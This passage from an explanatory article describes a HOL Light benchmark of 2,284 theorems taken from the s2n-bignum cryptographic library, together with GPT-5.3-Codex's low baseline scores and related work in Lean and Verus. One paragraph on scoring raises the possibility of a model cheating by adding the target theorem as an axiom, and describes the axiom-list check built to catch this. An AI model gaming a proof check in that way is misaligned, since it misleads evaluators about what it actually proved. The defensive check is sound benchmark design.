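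Rao and colleagues wanted a test unlike olympiad mathematics partly because AI systems had saturated miniF2F, a set of 488 olympiad-level problems, in 2025, and one had solved 99.4% of PutnamBench, which comes from a university competition. They also argued that success on such problems does not show that a model can prove things about real software, where a mistake can immediately affect security.

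A typical correctness theorem in s2n-bignum assumes certain conditions on the processor's registers and memory, such as where the input numbers are stored, and states that running a given sequence of ARM or x86 instructions leaves the right mathematical result in memory. To prove it, a person cuts the program into segments and works out how each instruction changes a symbolic state, in which letters stand for the unknown contents of registers. The state has to be simplified at every step. The prover also has to deal with matters that hardly arise in pure mathematics, such as byte order and whether two addresses overlap.

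The library was well suited to becoming a benchmark. In slides about it, Harrison (2024) listed among its distinctive features that verification is separate from writing the code and takes place in one general theorem prover. Rao and colleagues could therefore collect the theorems from the source files, remove the human proofs and keep the definitions and earlier results that each theorem needs. This gave 2,284 problems. Some are small facts about strings of bits, like this one:

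`word_or p (word_not q) = word_not(word_and (word_not p) q)`

In words, "$p$ or not $q$" is the same as "not both (not $p$) and $q$" for each bit. The human proof has two tactics. At the other extreme, HOL Light can take hours just to check the proof of a large routine.

A submission must first compile as a HOL Light tactic. HOL Light then runs it with a time limit of between two minutes and three hours, which Rao and colleagues set by timing the human proof three times. There is no partial credit. HOL Light allows users to add axioms, so a model could cheat by adding the theorem it was supposed to prove as an axiom. To prevent this, the scoring program compares the list of axioms before and after each attempt and rejects the proof if the list has changed.

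Rao and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex with one attempt per problem. It solved 101 problems (4.4%) at medium reasoning effort and 121 (5.3%) at high effort. The high-effort results were:

| Category | Problems | Answers that compiled | Proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts about bits | 311 | 140 | 27 |
| Facts about program states | 552 | 229 | 28 |
| Other auxiliary facts | 562 | 349 | 66 |
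| Correctness of ARM routines | 437 | 42 | 0 |
| Correctness of x86 routines | 422 | 6 | 0 |
| **Total** | **2,284** | **766** | **121** |

The model proved none of the 859 correctness theorems, which are the library's main purpose. But two-thirds of its answers failed before HOL Light tried them as proofs, and the test conditions help explain why. The prompt contained only the theorem's statement and one worked example from elementary algebra. The model had no access to the definitions, the machine code or HOL Light itself, so it could not see an error message and try again, as a person would. Rao and colleagues presented the result as an initial baseline, not a full estimate of what models can do.

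The low score also doesn't mean that language models can't write HOL Light, as the translated textbook proofs that Bernstein pointed out show.

Models do far better at verifying software when they get feedback. Yao tested GPT-5.4 on 423 tasks in Lean that require both a program and a proof that it meets its specification. The model solved 95.0% of them when it could search Mathlib and revise its work over up to 50 calls. Its success rate rose with the number of calls allowed.

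*An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (2026) describes CryptoProver, a system that used Claude models to verify the RustCrypto project's implementation of the ChaCha20 cipher, which nobody had formally verified before. In another experiment, it reconstructed the internal specifications and proofs for existing verified code, using about half as many lines of proof as the human version. The programs were in Rust, a higher-level language than machine code, and the proofs used Verus, which passes much of the proving to an automated solver. The s2n-bignum proofs have to follow the processor instruction by instruction, so they may remain considerably harder even for a model with the same kind of feedback.

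Rao and colleagues maintain a public leaderboard for their benchmark, but no later score has been found. It is therefore unclear how many of the 859 correctness theorems a current model could prove if it could use HOL Light interactively.
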